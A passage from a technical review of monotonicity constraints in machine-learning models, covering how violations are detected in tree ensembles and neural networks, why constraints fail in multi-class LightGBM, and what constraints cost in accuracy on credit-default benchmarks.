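| Random forest | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient boosting | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| AdaBoost | 8 | 7 | 5 |
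| Neural network | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **All unconstrained models (of 80)** | **66** | **58** | **42** |
| LightGBM with constraints | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Verification-based testing found violations in 66 of the 80 unconstrained models. It missed nine others in which at least one of the other two methods found violations. None of the nine was a LightGBM model, because the other two methods found no violations in those. At least one method therefore found violations in 75 of the 80 models, or 94 percent. Sharma and Wehrheim don't report this total, but it follows from the overlap they give.

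Their results for each data set also identify most of the five models that no method caught. The five were naive Bayes on Automobile, AdaBoost on a car evaluation data set, and three models trained on ESL, a small set of job applicant ratings. On seven of the ten data sets, all eight unconstrained models had violations.

The nine models whose violations only the simpler methods found were all trained on ESL or ERA, another set of job applicant ratings. Even on their own training data, their accuracy was below 62 percent, and below 30 percent on ERA. The researchers suspect that a decision tree trained to imitate such a model generalizes differently from it, and that the solver therefore searches in the wrong places. Developers looking for violations should therefore use more than one method.

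### What a detection proves

A detected violation is certain, because the real model has given two predictions in the wrong order. Models with no detections may also have violations, because the tree may imitate the model poorly or the search may reach its limit before finding one. For seven of the 90 models, the first tree was already monotone, so verification-based testing stopped without trying any pairs on the real model.

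Neither result shows how many people a violation would affect. The search stopped at the first violating pair, so a model whose violations affect half its applicants counts the same as one whose violations affect a single applicant. The inputs in that pair also need not resemble any real applicant.

However, a test that checks only predicted classes can miss violations. Suppose a two-class logistic regression lowers the log-odds by 0.01 for each extra year of age, when age is supposed to raise them. The probabilities are then in the wrong order for every pair of people who differ only in age. But the log-odds fall by 0.4 over 40 years, so the predicted class changes only for people who start with a probability between 50 and about 60 percent. For two-class models, a test of the probabilities would therefore find at least as many violations as a test of the classes.

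Sharma and Wehrheim also trained only one model for each combination of algorithm and data set. They point out that some algorithms are randomized, so retraining on the same data might produce a monotone model where the first had violations, or the reverse.

### Why logistic regression fails so often

Verification-based testing found monotonicity violations in logistic regression on eight of the ten data sets, and another method found them on ERA, for a total of at least nine. This may seem surprising, because logistic regression is too simple to have the dips and bumps that boosted trees pick up from a few noisy records.

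With two classes, the model is monotone only if the weights of all the constrained features have the right sign. Suppose each weight independently has a 20 percent chance of the wrong sign. The chance of at least one wrong sign is then

- 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent with two constrained features
- 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent with five
- 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent with ten.

Wrong signs are common when features are correlated. Heavier cars tend to have larger engines, for example, so a model of fuel use can give too much weight to one feature and compensate with a wrong-signed weight on the other. An association may also be reversed in the data itself, as in the bladder cancer trial, where logistic regression learned the wrong sign for tumor stage.

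With three or more classes, the model can also fail because its usual form doesn't use the order of the classes. It gives each feature a separate weight for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If a feature's weights are 0.1 for "low", 0.5 for "medium" and 0.3 for "high", increasing the feature raises the score for "medium" more than the score for "high", so the prediction can fall from "high" to "medium". The researchers don't report the weights, so we can't tell how often each explanation applies.

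### Which features should be monotone?

A violation is a mistake only if the feature should be monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the features based on their own assumptions and earlier work, and they list this choice among the threats to the validity of their results. They name the chosen features only for Adult, the census data set, so readers can't judge the choices for the other nine data sets.

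Even on the Adult dataset, researchers and developers disagree about which features should be monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim chose age, education, weekly working hours and capital gains. Auguste and colleagues constrained age, education and hours but not capital gains. *Monotonic*, a tutorial for Google's decision forest library YDF, constrains only age and hours. A model that predicts a lower income for someone because of a larger capital gain would violate the first set of constraints but could satisfy the other two.

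All three chose age, which is perhaps the most doubtful feature on the list. Earnings often stop rising late in a career. A model may therefore be right to give a 70-year-old a lower chance of earning over $50,000 than a 50-year-old who works the same hours, but the study would count this as a violation.

A group test also fails if just one feature in the group has a violation, and when several features rise together it doesn't show which one caused the failure. One bad assumption about a data set could therefore make all eight unconstrained models fail. The count of 75 supports the claim that ordinary training rarely produces a model that obeys a whole list of expected directions, but it is weaker evidence that 94 percent of ordinary models make a mistake that an expert would want to correct.

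### A newer count that starts from real records

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, covered fewer data sets of this kind but counted violations more informatively. They trained a neural network and a decision tree on each of two data sets: COMPAS, for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and German Credit, for classifying people by credit risk.

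The rules included "more felonies must not lower the predicted risk" and "asking for a larger loan must not make approval more likely". The researchers tested each rule by raising the feature and by lowering it. They ran 5,000 tests per direction, each starting from a record in the test set. All four models had violations. Together they broke 15 of 22 rules, counting a rule as broken if the model failed in either direction.

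The rates varied widely. When the researchers raised the number of misdemeanors, the neural network's predicted risk fell in about 620 distinct cases out of 5,000, or 12.4 percent. When they lowered it, the predicted risk rose in four cases, or 0.08 percent. Both tests check the same rule, so the difference must come from which pairs of records they compare. A likely reason is that most people have few misdemeanors, and raising the number creates records unlike almost anything in the training data.

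Starting from real records therefore doesn't guarantee realistic pairs, and a study that tested only one direction could have reported either rate. The decision tree had no violations of this rule, but it broke the loan rule on German Credit, where asking for a larger loan made approval more likely in about 2.4 percent of tests.

In six of the tests, no model had a violation. Christakis and colleagues found that in four of these the features almost never affected the predictions, which is mainly why the models passed. A newer tool, described in *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, finds the same number of violations in a median of 33 percent less time.

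### Two constrained models that still had violations

The most worrying result in the study of 90 models is that verification-based testing found violations in two of the ten constrained LightGBM models, one trained on Automobile and the other on Auto-MPG, a data set about fuel economy. The violations were rare. Neither of the other methods found any, and verification-based testing had to retrain its tree an average of 35 times for the Automobile model and 18 times for the Auto-MPG model. It needed ten or fewer retrainings for 61 of the 66 unconstrained models in which it found violations.

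A hard constraint should rule out even rare violations. Sharma and Wehrheim conclude that LightGBM doesn't entirely manage this, but they don't identify the cause. The most likely one is the number of classes. With three or more, gradient boosting builds a separate sum of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose an increasing constraint applies to each of these sums:

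| Class | Score when the feature is 9 | Score when the feature is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| High | 1.2 | 1.3 |

None of the scores falls, so every sum satisfies its constraint. Yet the prediction falls from high to medium.

This would also explain why the violations were rare. The score for "low" should fall as the feature rises, but the constraint prevents that. The scores for the higher classes can still rise, so most predictions move in the right direction. Violations remain only where a middle class's score rises more than a higher class's.

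The two data sets fit this explanation. Fuel economy is a number, so researchers have to divide it into classes to train a classifier, and Automobile's usual target is an insurance risk rating with several levels. The search found no violations in the constrained models for Adult, Diabetes and Mammographic, which each have two classes. But the researchers don't report how many classes they used for the car data, and nobody seems to have rerun the two models to check.

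An outdated library version is a less likely cause. The study cites LightGBM as of 2019, when it had only the midpoint method for enforcing constraints. CharlesAuguste (2019) complained in a proposed code change, *Less restrictive monotone constraints*, that this method was too strict, and LightGBM's developers added a looser one in March 2020. Overly strict bounds can reduce accuracy, but they don't create violations. A separate bug could still be the cause.

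Developers can avoid the problem with multiple classes. Kotłowski and Słowiński (2012), in *On Nonparametric Ordinal Classification with Monotonicity Constraints*, treat predicting ordered classes as a different task from ordinary classification. One approach is to train a constrained two-class model for each threshold, such as "at least medium" and "at least high", and to move the prediction up from the lowest class by one class for each threshold predicted to be met. Raising the feature can't change a threshold's prediction from met to unmet, so the predicted class can't fall.

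### What the libraries support now

Libraries differ in how they handle constraints with more than two classes. According to its user guide, scikit-learn doesn't support them. Its code stops with an error if a user tries to apply them. H2O's documentation page *monotone_constraints* lists the only outcome types that constraints work with, which include two-class outcomes but not multi-class ones. LightGBM's documentation entry for constraints has no such warning.

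LightGBM's monotone constraint has also failed for numerical predictions. In the September 2020 bug report *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly*, maurever (2020) trained a model to predict the 40th percentile of an outcome under a decreasing constraint, but the predictions were not monotone. A LightGBM maintainer confirmed that the constraint breaks for the quantile and mean absolute error objectives. For these objectives, LightGBM recalculates each leaf's value independently after building the tree.

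A simplified example shows how this can reverse the order of two leaves. Suppose the leaf for low feature values contains the outcomes 0, 6 and 6, and the leaf for high values contains 5, 5 and 8. The means rise from 4 to 6, so a check based on means would accept the split. But if the model then replaces the means with medians, the prediction falls from 6 in the low leaf to 5 in the high leaf.

The maintainer decided that this was not a bug and planned to add a warning for users who combine the two options. Although GitHub closed the report automatically, another maintainer later wrote that the problem didn't appear to be fixed and listed support for the combination as a feature request.

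In *MLCheck*, Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) extended verification-based testing to other properties that users can specify, and again warned that supposedly monotone classifiers can give non-monotone predictions. H2O can check that each prediction in a tree is consistent with those below it, but this check is off by default. A developer who relies on a constraint should at least run a direction test on the finished model, using the same objective and number of classes as in deployment.

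Such a test can still miss a problem that arises when the constraint works as designed. In *Monotone models*, Garve asked the maintainers of InterpretML, a library for interpretable models, to add monotonicity constraints. They replied that they had seen boosted models use correlated features to bypass a constraint imposed during training. Suppose a lender constrains the total number of late payments but not the number in the past year. The model can then lower the predicted risk as the past-year number rises. Another late payment raises both numbers, so the borrower's predicted risk could fall even though the constraint on the total holds.

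## Neural networks: violations found by solvers and in recent tests

Sharma and Wehrheim's solver searched a decision tree that imitated the model, so it sometimes looked in the wrong places. A solver can search a small neural network directly. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called COMET, which also repairs the violations it finds.

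### Searching the network directly

COMET works on networks made of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two logical statements, one for each case, describe this exactly. The statements for all the neurons together describe the whole network, so the solver doesn't need an imitation of it.

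For each case, COMET holds the unconstrained features fixed and searches the allowed range of the constrained ones for the lower input with the highest output and the higher input with the lowest output. The case has a counterexample if the lower input's output is above the case's own output or the higher input's output is below it. The search is exact, so it finds a counterexample whenever one exists in that range.

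Sivaraman and colleagues trained ordinary networks on four public data sets of real records and ran this search on every case.

| Data set and prediction | Constrained features | Test cases with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG, fuel economy | Weight | 6.4% |
| | Engine displacement | 53.0% |
| | Weight, displacement and horsepower | 54.7% |
| Boston Housing, house price | Number of rooms | 7.9% |
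| | Crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart Disease, presence of disease | Resting blood pressure | 74.9% |
| | Cholesterol | 88.0% |
| | Both | 98.9% |
| Adult, income level | Capital gains | 1.4% |
| | Weekly hours | 19.6% |

The two Adult rates are doubtful because the researchers' counts of test cases with counterexamples are in the opposite order, with 1,903 for capital gains and 84 for weekly hours.

A single bad prediction can produce the highest rates. Suppose a feature has ten possible values, and the network's outputs from lowest to highest value are 12, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only the first output is out of place, and the output falls at only one of the nine steps between neighboring values. But all ten values have a counterexample, because the first output is higher than each of the others. COMET's search also counts even the smallest fall.

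### Two repairs

COMET's first repair changes the predictions and leaves the network alone. Suppose a network predicts a price of $250,000 for a house with two rooms, $300,000 for three and $280,000 for four. The upper envelope replaces each prediction with the largest output at that number of rooms or fewer, which gives $250,000, $300,000 and $300,000. The lower envelope takes the smallest output at that number of rooms or more, which gives $250,000, $280,000 and $280,000. (Isotonic pooling would give both larger houses $290,000.)

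In symbols, the upper envelope is

u(x, z) = the maximum of f(x, z′) over all z′ ≤ z.

Raising z adds values to the set over which the maximum is taken, so the maximum can't fall. This holds for any model f.

When several features are constrained, the search has to cover them jointly. Suppose the output is 9 when two features are both low, 5 when exactly one is high and 6 when both are high. Searching one feature at a time would raise both 5s to 9. But when both features are high, it would find only the 5s and leave the output at 6, so the repaired output would fall from 9 to 6 when the second feature rises. A joint search would also find the 9 and raise the 6 to 9.

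COMET calculates the envelope by running the solver again for each prediction, which added a few seconds on Auto MPG, and the delay grew with the size of the network. The networks had only three layers of 12 or 16 neurons. A few seconds per prediction is much faster than the 48 minutes it took to find the worst violating pair anywhere in the input space for a single feature, but it would still be slow for a lender with a million applicants.

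The envelope had little effect on accuracy. On Boston Housing, the mean squared error fell from 14.37 to 14.19 with the constraint on rooms and to 14.02 with the constraint on crime. On Auto MPG, it rose from 9.33 to 9.63 for most combinations of features. These changes are much smaller than the variation between data splits. Accuracy on Heart Disease stayed at 85 percent even though almost every test patient had a counterexample, so most corrections must have been too small to change the predicted class.

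The choice between the two envelopes can matter more. In the example with ten values, the upper envelope would raise the other nine outputs to match the one bad prediction of 12, while the lower envelope would change only that prediction, reducing it to 2. Sivaraman and colleagues chose whichever envelope did better on the training data.

The second repair retrains the network on its own counterexamples. For each training case, COMET finds the worst counterexample on each side and adds both to the training data. The true outcomes for these invented cases are unknown, so COMET has to assign labels. For numerical predictions, it gives the counterexamples and the original case the average of their current predictions. For classification, it gives the counterexamples the label of the original case. Then it retrains the network and repeats the search.

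Retraining reduced the number of test counterexamples by 62 percent on average. It also improved some predictions, cutting the error on Boston Housing from 14.37 to 11.66 when crime was the constrained feature. But with both Heart Disease features constrained, about 40 of the original 60 test counterexamples remained. The search covers only the training cases, and each change to the weights can create a violation elsewhere. COMET therefore applies the envelope to the retrained network to restore the guarantee.

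### Two counts from 2026

Two recent studies counted violations in larger numbers, both on synthetic data. This has the advantage that the true relationship is known.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, trained small networks with one input on 100 noisy observations. They checked each network's curve at 10,000 evenly spaced points and counted a downward slope as a violation. Without a constraint, the curve sloped downward at 24 percent of the points on average, and all 100 training runs had at least one violation.

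The researchers made the true curve fall slightly across the middle third of the range so that the constraint would conflict with the data. A perfect model would therefore have a violation rate of 33 percent, which is higher than the networks' rate. This means the result doesn't show that networks often break rules that are true.

They also tried a network built from sine waves, which can follow very fine detail. It passed almost exactly through all 100 noisy observations and sloped downward at 37 percent of the points. Overfitting clearly contributed here, since a curve that follows the noise has to go down wherever one observation is lower than the one before it.

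Tan's synthetic data are a fairer test because the true risk never falls when an input rises. Each case is a history of 24 exposures, such as the amount a borrower owed at successive dates. In one version, the risk depends on the highest exposure. In the other, it depends on how far the highest exposure exceeds a threshold. Tan trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read a history one step at a time, and a simpler network that received only summaries such as the mean and maximum. A violation was a pair of histories in which one or more exposures rose but the score fell by more than a tiny numerical tolerance.

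The three kinds of unconstrained network had violations on 38.5 to 40.4 percent of 128,724 test pairs. Only about 1 percent of the pairs came from searches for worst cases, so those searches can't explain the high rates. When Tan raised exposures at random, the violation rate was 8.6 to 13.7 percent in the first version and 31.9 to 40.5 percent in the second.

The task itself probably explains much of this. More than half the test pairs raised a single exposure, which leaves the true risk unchanged unless that exposure is or becomes the highest. A network that had learned this almost perfectly would still move its score slightly, in the wrong direction about half the time. The observed rates for single exposures, 37 to 52 percent, fit this explanation. The networks also predicted well. In the first version, the better recurrent network had an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.754 for Tan's monotone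 network.

So neither count is a good estimate of how often a network in use would give someone a noticeably worse result for having a better record. COMET's rates come from real records, but they include any counterexample along a feature's whole range.

### Why a penalty leaves gaps

Because a soft penalty applies only at the points it checks, it is zero once the curve is rising at all of them, whatever happens between them. Suppose the points are a distance h apart and the slope of the learned curve is

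1 + 2 cos(2πz/h),

with one of the checked points at z = 0. The slope is 3 at every checked point and −1 halfway between them. The curve falls over a third of its range, but the penalty is zero. Wiedemann and colleagues saw this happen with their sine-wave network, which they checked at 200 fixed points during training. The penalty vanished while violations remained between the points.

They describe a second problem, which they call drift. A penalty acts only on points that violate the constraint. Once no violations are left, it has no effect, and further training to fit the data can bring violations back. In the one-input test, a penalty reduced the ordinary networks' violations from 24 percent of the points to 0.6 percent, but only 2 of 100 runs ended with none.

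The remaining violations were very small. The steepest downward slope averaged about 0.0003 with the penalty and 1.2 without it. The penalty might be enough for a developer who only wants to avoid visible reversals.

Penalties were much less effective in Tan's test, where they lowered the violation rate only to between 34.5 and 35.6 percent. Tan's networks had 24 inputs instead of one, so the sampled pairs covered far less of the input space. Tan also kept the penalty's weight fixed, while Wiedemann and colleagues increased it during training. A heavier penalty might have removed more violations but made the networks somewhat less accurate.

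Wiedemann and colleagues propose a better soft method. They train a second network whose output is always positive, and train the first network's slope to match that output. The match is never perfect, so training keeps adjusting the slope even when there are no violations. In the one-input test, none of the 100 runs had measured violations.

However, this method also checks only a sample of points, 10,000 at each training step. An even grid of that size would have 100 values per input with two inputs, but only about six with five. In further tests with convexity constraints, the method removed all measured violations in every run with two inputs, in only some runs with three, and in none with four or five.

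Wiedemann and colleagues also used 251 daily sets of real Nasdaq-100 option prices. A pricing model has to rule out price patterns that would allow a riskless profit. One rule is a monotonicity constraint: the total expected price variation must not fall as the time to expiry grows. Another limits how the predictions bend across strike prices. A network trained with a penalty broke at least one rule at about 0.06 percent of the points tested on the trained price surfaces, and the new method broke none. The comparison did not include an unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how common violations would be without any safeguard. Even rare violations matter because a standard formula for pricing other contracts has no valid answer where they occur.

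### A guarantee from the signs of the weights

Some networks can't violate monotonicity, whatever they learn. A negative weight can cause a violation in a network with one input z and two ReLU neurons, whose outputs are max(0, z) and max(0, z − 1). If the final output is the first minus twice the second, it rises to 1 at z = 1 and then falls. If the weight is +2 instead of −2, the output keeps rising, with a slope of 1 up to z = 1 and 3 after that.

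The same reasoning covers networks of any depth. If no weight is negative and no neuron's output falls when its total input rises, then raising an input to the network can't lower any output of the first layer. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so nothing falls there either, and so on up to the final score. If a constrained feature should lower the score, the developer reverses the feature's sign first. Unconstrained features can enter the network through weights of either sign.

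Developers can let the training algorithm choose any number θ and use an always-positive function of it, such as e^θ, as the weight, so they don't have to check signs during training. The guarantee then covers every point between the training cases. It also holds under dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network, often to estimate how uncertain its predictions are. Dropout multiplies weights by zero or a positive number, so none can become negative. Tan tested 200 such reduced networks and found no violations.

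According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), companies have already patented and deployed recurrent networks with restricted weights for credit-risk indicators.

### What the guarantee costs

Tan explains that the simplest version, which uses ReLU neurons with non-negative weights, can represent only convex responses, however large the network is. In the two-neuron example, the slope went from 1 to 3, and adding more of these neurons could not make the curve flatten as z grows. The network therefore can't represent diminishing returns, such as a risk that rises quickly with the first missed payments and slowly after that. Neurons with an S-shaped response, which flattens at both ends, remove this limit without affecting the guarantee.

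Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, studied how many parameters a monotonicity constraint adds to a network. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns a separate curve for each connection between neurons, which makes it easier to inspect. A list of coefficients determines each curve, and the curve always rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before. Krasnov and colleagues calculate each coefficient by adding e^ω to the previous one. Because e^ω is always positive, training can set ω to any number. If the weights are also positive, the whole network is monotone. It needs only one more parameter per output of each layer than the ordinary version.

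The network may also need more outputs if its job is to produce features for another program to use. Krasnov and colleagues prove that at most twice as many are enough to keep the same cases grouped together, under certain assumptions about the shape of the groups. The proof splits each non-monotone feature into a rising part and a falling part. For example, for z between −1 and 1,

z² = (z² + 2z) − 2z.

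Both z² + 2z and 2z increase throughout this range, so a monotone network can output them as two features. If k of the original N features are not monotone, the new network needs N + k features.

This result applies to features, not to a final score. A later program can subtract 2z from a feature to recover z², but that step isn't available for a score that must rise with z. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a monotone credit model will be as accurate as an unconstrained one with half as many neurons.

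The limited evidence on accuracy mostly favors constrained networks. On three synthetic tasks where the true function was monotone, the constrained network's median squared error was never above 0.05, while the unconstrained network's rose from 0.02 with two inputs to over 16,000 with six. An error that large probably reflects the instability of that particular network more than the usual benefit of a constraint.

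On real data, the new network did about as well as other monotone networks. It scored 69.6 on COMPAS, against 69.5 for a leading rival, and 89.6 on Heart Disease, against 91.3. Comparisons between monotone networks can't show how much monotonicity itself lowers scores, because all of them have the constraint.

Tan compared constrained and unconstrained networks on five kinds of synthetic risk. The monotone network's AUC ranged from 0.0004 below to 0.0023 above that of the better unconstrained recurrent network. But Tan generated the outcomes from the same kinds of summaries that the monotone network calculates, which made the task unusually well suited to it. In Wiedemann and colleagues' one-input test, the network with restricted signs fitted the data slightly worse than the unconstrained one, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.078. Some of the extra error was unavoidable because the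 true curve decreased in the middle.

### Models that predict without retraining

Tabular foundation models raise a new problem because developers use them without training them on their own data. A model such as TabPFN learns in advance from a large collection of tables, many of them synthetic. A lender then gives it a table of past borrowers with known outcomes and a list of new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes without changing its weights.

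These models are attractive to lenders. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods of predicting default on 14 data sets and 27 methods of predicting losses after default on seven. Two recent foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults rare, and unconstrained models are also most likely to learn chance reversals under those conditions.

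No one appears to have published a measurement of how often these models violate monotonicity in ordinary features such as income or tumor stage. They do break at least one other logical rule. A prediction of a wine's quality made without its color should equal the average of the predictions for red and white, weighted by how likely each color is. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) shows a wine for which TabPFN's prediction differs from that average.

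The closest evidence on monotonicity comes from *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, which counted rising survival curves, as described earlier. The constrained input was time, and the rises were small.

Monotonicity in time is probably easier for a model to learn than monotonicity in income, though. The researchers repeat each patient's record once for each time point, labeled by whether the patient has died by then. Within one patient's rows, the label can change from "alive" to "dead" but never back, so the training data repeatedly demonstrates the rule. A table of borrowers lists only one income per person and so has no such series, which means the violation rate for income could be much higher.

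Restricting the signs of the weights wouldn't work for an existing foundation model. The same weights have to handle every table, and a column that raises the outcome in one table may lower it in the next. For time, however, there are at least three other ways to enforce the constraint:

- Correct the curve after prediction. The researchers suggest isotonic regression or a running minimum, which replaces each survival probability with the lowest one so far. This is an envelope that needs no solver, because there are only a few time points to check.
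- Ask the model a different question. If it predicts the chance of dying in each interval among those still alive, multiplying the chances of surviving gives a curve that can't rise. With predicted risks of 10, 5 and 20 percent in three successive years, survival is 90, 85.5 and 68.4 percent. TabPFN gave its best results in this form.
- Build the rule into a new model's output. SurvivalPFN, a foundation model released in May 2026, predicts the probability of death in each interval and subtracts the running total from 1.

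Only the first method extends easily to features such as income. A lender could choose ten income levels, round each applicant's income down to the nearest one, and take the highest predicted score at that level or any lower one. Rounding is necessary because a model's output can still dip between two levels, just as a penalized network's can between two checked points. The result is monotone in income as long as the table of past borrowers stays the same, but income no longer distinguishes applicants who round to the same level. The number of predictions also grows quickly with the number of constrained features. With five features at ten levels each, a single applicant could require up to 100,000 predictions.

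## Credit default on five datasets: what constraints cost in accuracy

Most of the studies described so far used one or two data sets to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is constrained, often with too few cases to detect a small loss. Koklev measured it on five public credit data sets, using three libraries for gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost).

### How the benchmark works

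Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without for each library and data set, which gives 15 pairs. Both models in a pair had the same inputs, training records, test records and possible settings, such as the number of trees and their depth. For most data sets, the search tried 625 combinations for each model and kept the one that predicted best on held-out parts of the training data.

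Tuning the two models separately matters because constraints change which settings work best. With XGBoost, tuning led to deeper trees for the constrained model on four of the five data sets. On Give Me Some Credit, the constrained trees could be up to nine splits deep, compared with three for the unconstrained ones. A developer who adds constraints to a finished model without retuning it could lose more accuracy than Koklev measured.

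Koklev calls the relative loss the price of monotonicity. For AUC it is

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints.

If constraints lower the AUC from 0.780 to 0.771, for example, the relative drop in performance is 0.009 / 0.780 = 1.15 percent. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, the constrained model ranks nine fewer correctly. A negative drop means that the constraints improved the model. For error measures, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed.

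These percentages make losses of AUC look small because chance level is 0.5, not zero. The unconstrained model's AUC in the example is 0.280 above chance, and the constraints remove 3.2 percent of that margin. If its AUC fell to 0.5, the reported loss would be only 36 percent.

To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from each test set, picking borrowers at random, with repeats allowed, until each sample was as large as the test set. Koklev then calculated the accuracy lost to the constraints on each sample, using the same borrowers for both models, and reported the average and the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results.

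### Results by data set

The table shows how much worse the constrained models do on AUC, PR-AUC and the Brier score. The next part explains the last two measures. The AUC and Brier figures are averages over the three libraries, and the PR-AUC column gives the lowest and highest of the three.

| Data set | Training records | Default rate | Constrained inputs | AUC price | PR-AUC price | Brier price |
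|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 20.0% | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | −0.1 to 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6.7% | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | −0.1 to 0.6% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 30.0% | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.1 to 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan | 21,000 | 22.1% | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.3 to 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 4.7% | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 13.6 to 16.4% | 12.9% |

The 95 percent range for the loss in AUC from the constraints lay entirely above zero in ten of the 15 pairs and entirely below zero in none. So the constraints usually lowered AUC on these test sets, but on the two largest data sets the loss was tiny.

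The Lending Club data provide the best evidence that constraints reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on 225,277 loans from 2017 and 2018, much as a lender would apply a model to later applicants. However, Koklev constrained only three inputs: income, FICO score and debt-to-income ratio.

The German Credit result is much less informative. The test set has only 300 borrowers, and the 95 percent ranges for the three libraries together span −1.9 to 3.2 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a useful gain or with a bigger loss than the average on Polish Bankruptcy.

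The loss in AUC from imposing constraints depended less on the library than on the dataset. It averaged 0.6 percent with CatBoost and 0.9 percent with each of the other two libraries, but no library had the smallest loss on every dataset.

### What the AUC figure hides

Constraints lower AUC by 2.4 percent on Polish Bankruptcy, a dataset of financial ratios used to predict which Polish companies will go bankrupt. The loss may be more serious than it sounds, because when outcomes are as rare as bankruptcy, AUC can hide serious mistakes among the cases with the highest predicted risk.

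PR-AUC is more sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose a bank flags the companies with the highest predicted risk. Precision is the share of flagged companies that go bankrupt, and recall is the share of bankrupt companies that the bank flagged. Flagging more companies raises recall and usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking gets a PR-AUC close to the bankruptcy rate, which is 0.047 here.

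The Polish test set has 3,151 companies, about 148 of which went bankrupt. A perfect model would rank those 148 above the other 3,003. A model that put 100 healthy companies at the top and ranked everything else perfectly would still have an AUC of 0.967, because nearly all the healthy companies would be below all the bankrupt ones. But the first 100 companies the bank flagged would all be false alarms, and the PR-AUC would be only about 0.39.

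Koklev's constrained models were less extreme, but their losses show the same pattern. PR-AUC fell by 13.6 percent with CatBoost, 14.8 percent with XGBoost and 16.4 percent with LightGBM. A bank that uses the ranking to decide which companies to examine first would care more about these losses than about the 2.4 percent.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts a risk of 20 percent, a borrower who defaults contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a borrower who repays contributes 0.2² = 0.04. On the Polish Bankruptcy dataset, the score was 12.7 to 13.0 percent worse with constraints.

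Koklev mostly interprets this as worse calibration, but that doesn't follow from the Brier score alone. Suppose 10 percent of companies have a 41 percent risk of bankruptcy and the rest have a 1 percent risk, for an average of 5 percent. A model that predicts these risks exactly has a Brier score of 0.033. A model that predicts 5 percent for every company scores 0.0475, even though its predictions also match the observed frequency. The second model is worse only because it doesn't separate risky companies from safe ones. The large fall in PR-AUC suggests that the constrained models had at least some of this problem.

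### What happened when Koklev reversed the constraints

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, predicted risk could never rise as late payments increased. This raised the average loss in AUC from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and the average worsening in Brier score from 3.0 to 11.0 percent.

Reversing the constraints lowered AUC most on Give Me Some Credit, by 21.2 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for constraints in the correct directions. If the unconstrained AUC was 0.80, about what Chen and Ye's models had on these data, it would fall to 0.63, less than half as far above the chance level of 0.5. The drop was 9.7 percent on Lending Club, 5.6 percent on Taiwan, and 2.5 percent on German Credit, though the last could be due to chance.

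The losses are large because a reversed constraint prevents the model from using the pattern in the data. The training algorithm's safest option is to leave such an input almost unused, as it did with tumor stage in the constrained bladder cancer model. On Give Me Some Credit, the constrained inputs include all three counts of late payments, so the model loses much of its best information.

The test shows that Koklev's directions, taken together, agree with the records. It also suggests that a developer who gets all the directions backwards, perhaps by misreading how the data encode risk, would probably notice. But because Koklev reversed them all at once, the test provides little evidence about any single direction. One wrong constraint among nine could reduce accuracy very little and go unnoticed.

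The constraints on the Taiwan data may include such a mistake. Koklev requires predicted risk never to fall as a customer's credit limit rises, reasoning that greater exposure brings greater risk. But banks tend to give high limits to customers they trust, so a high limit could easily indicate low risk. Koklev also constrains marital status, as TensorFlow's tutorial did, although the marital status codes have no natural order. The 1.1 percent loss in accuracy may therefore be larger than the loss from constraining only the six repayment inputs. Wang and Gupta constrained only those six on the same data and still saw accuracy fall. Dropping one constraint at a time and retraining would show which ones reduce accuracy most.

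Even then, the loss in accuracy can't prove that a constraint's direction is right, because it only measures how well the constraint agrees with the records. In the bladder cancer trial, a constraint that forced the predicted risk down at higher stages would probably have fitted the records well, but would have been dangerous for a doctor to use in deciding whom to treat.

Koklev suggests that developers reconsider their constraints if these reduce AUC about as much as reversed constraints do. The Polish Bankruptcy dataset comes closest to this, since reversing all 41 constraints made the loss in AUC only 1.6 times as large.

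### Why a correct constraint can reduce error

A constraint can't make a model more accurate on its training data, because it limits what the model can fit, but a correct constraint can improve accuracy on new cases by removing mistakes that come from noise.

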